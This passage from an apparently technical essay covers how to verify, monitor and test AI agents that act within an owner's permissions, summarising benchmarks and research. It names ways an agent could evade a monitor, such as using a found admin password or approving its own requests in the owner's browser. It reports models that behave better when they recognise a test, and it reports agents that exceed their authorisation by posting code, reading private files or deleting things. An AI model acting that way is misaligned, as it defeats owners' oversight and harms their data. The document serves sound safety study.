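If account 41 disappears, the command must have passed through the monitor (1), which labelled it `delete(41)` (2). The monitor released it, so the record contained an unused approval (4), and the owner must have given that approval (3). The agent therefore can't delete an account without her approval.

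None of the four assumptions is about the model, so the conclusion holds even if the model is confused, has been taken over by a customer's message, or is deliberately trying to get around the rule. He and colleagues use the same kind of argument for their monitor. Doshi and colleagues also insist that something independent of the agent must enforce the rules.

All the doubt now falls on the assumptions:

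| Assumption | How it could be false | What the owner could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Every deletion passes the monitor | The agent finds the hosting company's administrator password in an old settings file | The whole database, with nothing in the trace |
| The labels are correct | A tool that merges two accounts deletes one of them, and nobody labelled it as a deletion | One account per merge, while the trace shows no violation |
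| The approvals are genuine | The agent can use a browser in which the owner is logged in, and presses "approve" itself | Every decision she reserved, while the trace shows that she made it |
| The monitor follows its rule | After a crash, it reloads an old record in which used approvals still count | A restored account, deleted again without a new approval |

Each assumption needs its own check. The owner can look for other routes by listing every password that works on the database and where each one is stored. She can protect her approvals by giving them only on a phone that the agent can't reach. The labels are the hardest to check, for the reasons that came up when she wrote the rules.

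The monitor's logic is the easiest part to prove correct. Doshi and colleagues searched traces up to a fixed length, which would miss a fault that takes one more step. The shop's monitor is simple enough for a proof that covers traces of any length. Its record is correct at the start, when it contains no approvals. If the record is correct before an event, it is also correct afterwards, because an approval adds one entry and a deletion uses one up. The record is therefore correct after every step. The proof doesn't cover a crash that replaces the record with an old copy, so whoever writes the monitor has to handle that separately.

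The harness can also check for signs that an assumption has failed. In He and colleagues' system, each tool has a contract that specifies what the tool must return. If a result breaks the contract, the system aborts the task, because the proof of the agent's plan relied on that contract. The shop's monitor could likewise abort the task if `delete_account` reported that it had removed two accounts.

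If the owner thinks each of the four assumptions has at most a 1% chance of being false, the chance that any of them is false is at most 4%, even if the failures are related. That is far from certainty, but people can inspect and repair all four assumptions, which nobody can yet do for a model's learned behavior.

The argument also proves only that the owner approved each deletion, and she may not have read the request. Even with the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved 24% of unsafe requests. If the agent made a bad request in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and the owner approved 24% of them, a bad deletion would get through about once in 42,000 sessions, so she still has a reason to find out how often the model makes bad requests.

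### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent completes *n* test sessions without making a forbidden request. If the true rate of such requests is *p* per session and the sessions are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n       =  0.05
n · ln(1 - p)   =  ln(0.05)  =  -3.00
n · p           ≈  3              because ln(1 - p) ≈ -p for small p
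p               ≈  3 / n
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests.

| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To support her claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions fail, the owner needs about 30,000 sessions without a failure. At one a night, that would take 82 years. If each session used its full $50 budget, the tests would cost $1.5 million. A single failure would raise the required number of sessions to about 47,000.

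How much this bound matters depends on the number of sessions. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the shop would get one forbidden request about every 27 years if it ran one session a night, while a company whose agents run 100,000 sessions a day would get about ten a day. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the tests don't show that.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. A million miles without a failure gives only about 63% confidence in that bound. The 95% upper bound is three failures per million miles.

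### When clean runs mislead

The rule of three assumes that the test sessions are a random sample of the sessions the agent will handle in use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this kind of assumption can fail after a self-driving car goes on sale, because other drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The million test miles would then no longer represent the conditions the car drives in. Similarly, the shop agent might pass every test in March and then face its first Christmas sale, with a new payment provider and hundreds of angry emails. Attackers break the assumption deliberately by looking for the rare message that makes the agent fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

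A count of 30,000 clean sessions with an old model version also doesn't give a bound for a new one, even if the developer has improved the model. Changing the agent's instructions or tools can make the count unreliable too.

Repeated tests may add less information than they seem to. Suppose the owner runs 100 tasks 300 times each, and the agent's success depends almost entirely on the task. She has 30,000 sessions without a failure but has learned about only 100 tasks, so the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3 in 100. The same problem arises if she writes thousands of tests from one template.

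#### Models that recognise tests

The most worrying failure occurs when a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason tests alone can't rule out that a model is deliberately deceiving its evaluators.

Models can often tell whether they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better with records of agents at work than with ordinary chats.

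In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. That alone doesn't prove that they behaved differently, but when the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. These models are now old, and newer ones are probably at least as good at spotting a test.

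If the shop agent recognised 90% of its test sessions and always behaved well in those, only 3,000 of the 30,000 would be evidence of how it normally behaves. The bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognised all of them, the owner would have no bound. The clean results would be the same in each case, so she couldn't tell from them which one she was in.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

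A bound on the failure rate doesn't help the owner notice when a particular session is going wrong. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates, at each step, the probability that the agent will stay within the rules, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

The system first reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. The system then counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on at the next step, which gives a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

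Suppose the shop agent has taken the site offline for an update, and the owner considers more than an hour offline unsafe. Past runs might give these probabilities:

```
Offline, tests passing:   90%  back online
                          10%  tests start failing

Offline, tests failing:   50%  tests pass again
                          20%  tests still failing
                          30%  offline for more than an hour (unsafe)
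```

Let *u* be the chance of ending up unsafe when the tests are passing, and *v* the chance when they are failing. The site is safe once it is back online, so:

```
u = 0.1v
v = 0.5u + 0.2v + 0.3

u = 0.04,   v = 0.40
```

The site has a 96% chance of staying safe while the tests pass, and a 60% chance once they start failing. A monitor with a threshold of 70% would step in at that point, while there is still time to restore the old version. A rule against being offline for more than an hour would be violated only after the hour was over.

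Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor steps in when the chance of staying safe is | Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no monitor) | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Below 50% | Stop the agent | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Below 90% | Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Below 90% | Warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the work. Warning the agent instead was a better compromise. But the warning is only text added to the prompt, so the agent can ignore it.

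Early warnings can also bring false alarms. In driving simulations, the monitor predicted every violation. At a threshold of 70%, its warnings came up to 39 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came up to 16 seconds ahead, and less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios.

#### The conditions on its guarantee

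The method can come with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With enough recorded runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimated probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. For the household tasks, the strongest version of this guarantee needs between 530 and 100,000 runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 per task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results, though the results are evidence that the monitor is useful.

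Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only errors from having too little data. It also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next (the Markov assumption). In the shop, an agent whose tests have failed once may be about to fix them, while one whose tests have failed ten times may be stuck. If the model treats both as "tests failing", its 60% estimate will be wrong for both, however many runs it has learned from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of states. A model update could also change the probabilities.

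A margin of error of 10 percentage points is enough to decide when to intervene in a risky update, but it is far too wide to show that something happens less than once in 10,000 sessions. The number of runs required grows roughly with the square of the precision, so narrowing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 10,000 times as many runs.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want much stronger guarantees for powerful AI systems than tests can give. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers reduced that share to under 0.4% once they understood the theory better.

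Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification or calculates a bound on the chance that it doesn't. The shop's deletion proof is a small example. Its world model describes which commands reach the database and what they do there, and its specification is the rule about approvals.

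Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough for such proofs to mean much. He also thinks its supporters are promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal doesn't depend on failure rates of 0%, because a specification can allow for some probability of harm and the verifier can quantify that probability.

Ammann answers the doubts about world models by saying that a model can be right without being exact. It may be possible to prove that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees even when it is impossible to predict the temperature. The shop's model only needs to be right that calling `delete_account(41)` affects no account except number 41, so it doesn't have to predict what customers will order.

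Zac Hatfield-Dodds took part in the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, but declined to be a co-author. He argues that supporters use well-understood, closed settings to show that the idea is feasible, and today's general AI systems to show that it is important. He calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can find useful bounds of this kind for general AI systems. A bound can be correct but useless, like a proof that the shop will take between zero and a billion dollars tomorrow. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that predicting the biological effects of DNA well enough would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

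He also objects that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its designers had a guarantee. This objection is less convincing, because every guarantee rests on assumptions, and monitoring can show when one of them stops being true.

Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, answers the DNA example with a much simpler scheme, in which a board of experts would list the sequences that are safe to make and a "gatekeeper" would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else. The gatekeeper wouldn't need to model biology. A complicated AI system could propose anything, but it would have to supply a proof that its proposal met the rules, and a simple program would check the proof.

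This is a good answer for DNA machines and for the shop, but giving it means accepting much of what the critics say. The proof covers whether a sequence is on the list, but the experts still have to judge whether the sequence is safe. Similarly, the owner can prove that she approved every deletion, but not that her agent will never harm a customer, because nobody can write down every way it might. Dantas and colleagues found no existing approach that gives sound and complete checks, works on large tasks, captures what people meant and also leaves the agent useful.

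Guarantees also weaken over time if the world model might be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof based on it holds for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the shop agent makes 300 tool calls a night, this lower bound is 97% for one night and 41% for thirty. Ammann suggests verifying shorter stretches of work, checking whether new observations fit the model, and switching to a trusted backup system if they don't. In the shop, the harness would switch the agent to HALT.

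## Testing whether agents stay within what they were permitted

The owner's monitor can block an unapproved deletion, but it can't detect every way the agent might exceed its permission. Suppose she asks the agent to find out why the checkout is failing, and it posts her code in a public forum to get help. No rule about customer records covers that. For actions like this, she depends on the model to stay within what she asked for, and she has to test it to find out how often it does.

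### Building a fair test

A test of whether an agent stays within its permissions has to make the forbidden action possible. Suppose the owner sets up a copy of the shop and asks the agent to suggest which old discount codes she could delete. Deleting any would overstep its permission. But if the copy's database refuses every deletion, the agent can't fail, and she has tested the database settings instead of the agent. The agent also has to be able to finish the job using only permitted actions. Otherwise it must either give up or overstep, and the test will mostly measure how readily it gives up.

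The agent must also be able to reach the owner, or somebody playing her, because an agent with no way to ask may guess. In AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues' test, a language model plays the owner. It replies only when the agent contacts it. It accepts proposals within the agent's scope, refuses those outside it, and answers questions without volunteering the limits of that scope. The test keeps running after the agent finishes the task, because an agent may deliver its list of suggestions and then start deleting.

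Tests need to score separately whether an agent finished the job, whether it did only what it was permitted to do, and whether it caused harm, because an agent like Emily's can finish the job and harm nobody but still exceed its permissions.

Zhang and colleagues score a task this way by writing a contract that lists the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions outside the agent's authority. The agent completes the task if it meets at least one criterion, and it exceeds its authorisation if it takes at least one of those actions. In one task, a programmer asks the agent to diagnose an error and lets it consult a forum, but not post there from the programmer's account. One agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authorisation.

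An agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of temptations. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing two versions of each task. The agent should act in one version, while a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% on the 263 pairs. AuthorizationBench would also expose an agent that refuses everything, because the agent would complete no tasks, but it doesn't deduct points for needless questions.

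### How often agents overstepped

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, drawing on news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a task that an agent could carry out, then made 242 more tasks by changing one feature of an existing task, such as its setting, its stakes, or the source of the pressure on the agent. Two reviewers checked 35 of the 286 tasks. One judged 94% of them well designed, and the other 100%.

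The researchers ran every task once with each of the 24 combinations of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the traces. A person independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model about overstepping in 97.

Agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 10.5%, and highest for GLM 5.3, at 26.6%, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. Averages for the three harnesses ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7%, but the harness could still matter for a particular model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

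Even in the runs where agents completed their task, they acted outside their authorisation 19.1% of the time. They also did so in some unfinished runs. In one, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and reached the step limit without completing the task.

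Zhang and colleagues compared several conditions:

| Comparison | Out-of-authorisation rate |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Forbidden action does direct harm / does no direct harm | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Injected instruction / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the principal before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

More reasoning did not reliably change how often agents overstepped. Across pairings of model and harness, the change in the rate ranged from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 5.6, and none was clearly larger than chance would produce. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could also be due to chance. Even so, more than a third of all oversteps came from tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm.

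An injected instruction is text that somebody plants in the agent's surroundings to tell it to take a forbidden action or to misstate what the user has allowed. Ordinary pressure comes from sources such as the user's own settings, notes from earlier sessions, or a colleague's message. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure. One possible reason is that developers train their models to resist injected instructions, which often look suspicious. The result also depends on how strong the researchers made each kind of pressure. Still, a company that tests its agents only against attackers would miss overstepping under ordinary pressure, which is at least as common.

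#### Whether asking helps

Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped less often, but this doesn't prove that asking prevented anything. The agents decided for themselves when to ask, and they may have asked mainly in tasks where the limit was easy to notice. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the tasks have an obvious limit and half have a hidden one, and asking has no effect at all:

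| Limit | How often agents ask | How often agents overstep, whether or not they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50% | 10% |
| Hidden | 14% | 28.4% |

The two groups of runs would then have these rates:

```
Asked:        (0.25 · 10%  +  0.07 · 28.4%) / 0.32  =  14.0%
Did not ask:  (0.25 · 10%  +  0.43 · 28.4%) / 0.68  =  21.6%
```

Agents asked a question in 32% of runs. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the kind of work, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in those runs. But they didn't adjust for how easy each task's limit was to notice. They also counted any question asked before the agent finished the task, so some questions could have come after an overstep. To show that asking reduces overstepping, an experimenter would have to decide at random which runs include a question.

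The 19.2% could be too high an estimate of how often the shop agent will overstep on an ordinary night, because Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known way of going wrong and a reason to do it. It could also be too low, because they counted only the forbidden actions listed in the contract, and because each run lasted at most five minutes while the shop agent works for up to two hours.

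### Judging an action and taking it

Testing an agent while it works is expensive, so its owner might prefer to describe an action to the model and ask whether it should go ahead. To test how far such answers can be trusted, Pochampally asked ten models about each DelegationBench scenario five times and compared their answers with those of three computer-science students.

Agreement with the students was a poor measure. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword program that requests a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases suggesting that something is missing, asks for permission if the text outside the instruction contains one of 14 risky-sounding words, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But in the 48 matched pairs, where the two scenarios differ in one important feature, the program's answer changed in only 9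 pairs (19%), while the models' answers changed in 46% to 71%. Pochampally wrote the program after seeing the scenarios, so the comparison with the models wasn't fair, but the result still shows that a system can score well without distinguishing permanent deletions from reversible ones.

The wording of the question also affected how often models chose to act. When Pochampally presented the same 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, the share in which the model chose to act varied by only 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. An owner who tried only one format could misjudge how cautious her model is.

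The models then received those scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools that included a way to ask the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but it ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash were 40.0% and 6.7%. Flash-Lite had agreed with the students more than any other model did, so choosing an agent by that score would have meant choosing one that rarely asks.

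Several things changed between judging and acting, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop. The model no longer saw a proposed action and had to come up with its own. The format of its reply was different, and nobody mentioned permission. Asking less often also doesn't necessarily mean the model overstepped, because it could have chosen actions that needed no approval.

The students' answers are also an unreliable standard. All three agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.54 on whether to act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. In 12 scenarios, the user hadn't requested the proposed action. The models rarely chose to act in these, but in 8 of them most of the students would have. Some apparent overstepping may therefore be behaviour that reasonable users would accept.

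#### When somebody writes the rule down

The results were very different when a written rule settled whether to act or ask. Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies and tested them on both kinds of case. Each model's accuracy, averaged across the two kinds, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also correctly made all 17 decisions taken from retail tasks with working tools, and never attempted an unauthorised action.

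These models can therefore follow a permission rule while they work, at least in short tasks where the rule gives a clear answer. The shop agent's task is harder because it may need to apply the owner's rule hundreds of tool calls after receiving it.

#### Seeing the problem and continuing

Liu and colleagues found that agents can have the information they need to stop and still carry on. Some of their tasks contain a problem that the agent can discover only by using its tools. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received a tool result that showed the problem. In one case, GPT-5.4 quoted a label marking material as confidential and embargoed, then reproduced the material. In another, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

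*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) suggests one way a model can judge that an action should be blocked and still take it. The researchers studied three models whose parameters are public. When the models were choosing what to do, their internal states still contained information about whether an action was safe. The researchers then altered those states. Changes that reliably made a model judge that an action should be blocked affected its preference for taking the action much less than changes aimed directly at that preference. If this holds for larger models, training a model to recognise forbidden actions may do less to prevent them than one would expect from the model's answers.

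### Stating the scope and the target

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of a written scope in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, but some agents also delete the settings file.

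The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions. One contains a block of text that describes what the user consents to, and the other leaves it out. Everything else is identical. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models:

| Model | Overstepped with the scope stated | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

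The results are a warning to test designers, because a test whose prompt lists what the agent may do measures whether the agent follows the list, not whether it can infer what the user would allow. They are good news for the shop owner, who can add such a list to her own instructions in a few minutes.

She shouldn't count on a benefit this large, however, because the evidence that a written scope helps is better than the evidence for how much it helps. When Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, the files and the kinds of temptation, stating the scope reduced GLM-4.6's overstepping rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Results from the small set of scenarios also varied between rounds. Without the scope statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 6.6% of runs in one round and 21.1% in another.

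#### What the agent should act on

A permission can specify the kind of action without specifying its target. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. They worded each request in 32 ways without changing the system or the correct action. Some versions name the exact target, while others use a phrase like "the old one" that could fit several things.

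When agents acted on requests that named the target, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. This fell to 8.6% when the target was described most vaguely. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but many still picked a plausible target and went ahead. The possible damage made little difference to how often they acted, which was in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system.

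The paper's abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. The models tested were fairly small or old, so current ones may do better.

The shop owner can reduce these errors by writing "delete the branch `fix-tax-2025`" instead of "clean up the old branch". But even with an exact target, agents did more than necessary in 31% of the runs in which they acted. The risk was greatest in systems such as traffic routing or alerts, where one setting affects many things.

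### Why the results depend on the harness

In Ji and colleagues' tests, the harness affected how often agents asked the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. In OpenCode it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run, without finishing the task or asking a question. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option, but they didn't test this.

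The harness also affected how often agents overstepped. In the larger benchmark from *Overeager Coding Agents*, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands stopping to ask whether to continue.

The reported rates of overstepping are probably somewhat too high. A person relabelled a sample of 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged weren't oversteps. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was also among the most common sources of reported overstepping.

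*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for situations in which a particular agent oversteps. It divides 1,000 scenarios into 120 groups according to the type of overstep and how the user expresses permission. After each batch of runs, it updates its estimate of how often the agent oversteps in each group. To choose the next batch, it draws a plausible rate for each group from those estimates and favours the groups with the highest draws. It therefore returns to groups where the agent oversteps often, while still trying groups it has tested little. Each type of overstep gets at least 15 runs. SNARE also adds one or two small pressures to each scenario before running it.

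In SNARE's 10,000 runs with 20 combinations of harness and model, agents overstepped 19.5% of the time, with individual combinations ranging from 4.8% to 57.2%. SNARE deliberately does more runs where the agent is weakest, so the overall figure measures how often it could provoke an overstep. For that reason, the
 near match with AuthorizationBench's figure means little.

SNARE also reversed the ranking of the harnesses. OpenHands, which had the lowest rates in the earlier benchmark, had the highest average, at 36%. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 42.8%, compared with 1.1% before. Scoring probably explains part of the difference, because SNARE counts a run as an overstep if the agent adds or deletes a file that the scenario didn't call for, even if the user would have accepted the change. The scenarios and some settings also differed.

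According to *SNARE*, the choice of harness explains 56% of the variation between combinations of harness and model, and the model only 21%. But Zhang and colleagues found hardly any difference between the averages of their three harnesses. Neither result shows which harness is safest, so the owner should test the exact combination she plans to use, with her own definition of an overstep.

### Three explanations

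Agents may overstep because nobody made the permission clear, because they fail to apply a rule they know, or because they put finishing the task first. These causes need different remedies, since clearer instructions would help when the permission is unclear but would do little for an agent that ignores clear instructions in order to finish the task.

Unclear permission is the best-supported explanation for overstepping. In two experiments that changed only the wording of a request, removing the scope statement or replacing the target's name with a vague description made overstepping more common. The near-perfect results with explicit rules also support this explanation. But unclear permission can't be the whole explanation. When Pochampally showed the models an action and asked them to judge it, they were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to approve it if the user hadn't requested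 it. The models could evidently tell requested actions from unrequested ones, at least when the question drew their attention to the difference.

That makes it plausible that the models knew the rules but failed to apply them. The models asked less when working than when judging, and Liu and colleagues' agents continued after receiving the warning. However, those agents may not have understood what the warning meant for the task. The explicit-rule tests are also evidence that models can turn at least some rules into actions.

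The main evidence that pressure to finish makes agents overstep is that models tend to act in general. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the average model was right in 80.6% of the cases where it should act and 59.1% of those where it should stop. In Ji and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 acted in 83% of runs and led in both fully correct results and oversteps. A model would behave this way if its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, but also if it didn't notice reasons to stop. AuthorizationBench doesn't settle the question, because all its tasks contain some kind of pressure and could be finished by the permitted route. None of these studies compared the same task with and without pressure to finish.

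The explanations probably work together. An agent that isn't sure whether it may delete an account is more likely to decide that it may if deleting the account would complete its task.

#### An experiment to separate them

Pochampally proposes running the same unclear scenarios with and without a visible proposed action, with and without any mention of permission, and with different reply formats. This would show why models ask less when they work. To separate all three explanations, the experiment would also have to vary the pressure to finish.

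In the shop, a duplicate customer account could be making a test fail. The agent may change the code so that it handles duplicates, but the quickest way to pass the test is to delete the account. The experimenter would vary three things independently:

| Change | If overstepping falls, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| The request says "don't change customer records without my approval" | Unclear permission |
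| Before each change to the database, the harness asks the model whether the change is permitted, then lets it do as it likes | Failure to apply a known rule |
| The permitted repair takes one edit instead of twenty, with no deadline | Pressure to finish |

This gives eight versions of each task, which the experimenter would assign at random. In every version, the agent could ask the owner, and nothing would block the deletion. If the agent made a forbidden deletion, the model's answers to the harness would help explain why. If it had answered that the deletion was permitted, it misinterpreted its permission. If it had answered that the deletion was forbidden, it identified the rule correctly but didn't apply it.

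Any question just before a deletion might make the model suspicious, so in the versions without the permission question, the harness should insert an irrelevant one, such as whether the command is spelled correctly.

The experiment could be small. Detecting a fall in overstepping from 20% to 10% takes about 200 runs with a change and 200 without it. Each run can count towards all three comparisons, so 400 runs in total would be enough if they used different tasks. The experimenter would need more runs to test whether the causes reinforce each other, for example whether pressure matters only when the permission is unclear.

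### Training agents to stay within scope

Ji and colleagues suggest training models to ask when the target or scope is unclear, to act when it is clear, and to be more careful with destructive actions, but they didn't try it. In the closest experiments, fine-tuning taught Qwen3.5-9B when to escalate a prediction, and other training made OpenAI's o3 take far fewer covert actions in tests, though partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Neither experiment measured whether the model stayed within what a user had permitted, so it is still unclear how much training would reduce overstepping or how many needless questions it would add.

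Comparisons between existing models suggest that agents could get better at stopping when they should while becoming only slightly worse at acting when they should. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped correctly in 65.4% of the cases where it should, compared with 43.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. It handled 90.5% of the cases where it should act, compared with 91.7% for Flash. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly more often than either, at 79.0%, but handled only 76.5% of the cases where it should act. These models differ in size and in much of their training, so the comparison can't show what caused the improvement in stopping. Some of Opus's errors may also have been failed tasks, not needless refusals.

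DelegationBench shows a similar pattern for judgements. GPT-OSS-20B chose to act in 59% of the scenarios where most of the students would have held back, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 20%. Flash-Lite needlessly held back only slightly more often, in 29% of the scenarios where the students would have acted, compared with 26% for GPT-OSS-20B. But Flash-Lite almost stopped asking once it had to carry out the work. Training a model on judgements alone might therefore improve its answers without changing what it does.

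To decide whether such training was worthwhile, the owner would need to know how often agents at work overstep and how often they ask needless questions. If training reduced oversteps from 19 to 10 in every 100 tasks but added 30 needless questions at $5 each, the questions would cost $150, or about $17 for each overstep avoided. That would be worth paying if the agent would otherwise have deleted customers' accounts, but not if it would only have renamed a file. The training would also be worth less if the extra questions made her read the important ones less carefully.

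## Checking conduct after release and learning from incidents

Tests measure how often the agent fails, but if the owner finds that customer account 52 is missing, she needs to know what happened to that account. The agent's own explanation may be wrong, so she needs a log good enough for an outsider to judge what part the agent, the harness and the owner each played.

### What to record

The harness should write an entry like this for every tool call, including the ones it refuses:

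```
Entry 212      3:02 a.m.
Mode           UNATTENDED, set by the owner at 11:00 p.m.
Tool call      delete_account(52)
Rule applied   deletion rule, version 2
Decision       held; request 9 sent to the owner
Owner saw      "Delete account 52: J. Silva, 14 orders"
Answer         approved at 3:09 a.m. from her phone
Result         database reports one account deleted
Versions       model, harness, instructions and tools in use
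```

Each log entry needs to record the mode, because a call allowed in one mode may not be allowed in another. Running a command on the test system, for example, needs approval in SUPERVISED but not in UNATTENDED. The entry also needs the version of the rule that applied, because the owner has rewritten her deletion rule twice. It needs the text she saw when she approved the call, because approving "clean up a duplicate" is a more forgivable mistake than approving the deletion of a named customer with 14 orders. Refused calls belong in the log too. An agent that tries and fails forty times to reach the database does no damage, but the owner would want to know about it.

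The agent must not be able to edit any of these records. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. This also stops well-meaning people from tidying up the log before an investigation.

The log should also include the model's reasoning where the model writes it out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Training can make this evidence unreliable if it rewards reasoning that merely looks good, so OpenAI's September guidelines keep the reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score the model.

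### Replaying the log

To replay a log, a program reads the entries in order, applies the specification to each one, and compares its verdicts with what the monitor did. Suppose the night's log contains these events:

| Event | Version 2 of the rule | Version 3 of the rule | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner approves deleting account 52 | | | |
| Owner withdraws the approval | | | |
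| Agent calls `delete_account(52)` | allow | forbid | allowed it |

Unlike version 2, version 3 mentions withdrawals. If version 2 was in force that night, the monitor worked correctly and the rule was wrong. The owner can run version 3 over every old log to check whether the same thing has happened to other customers.

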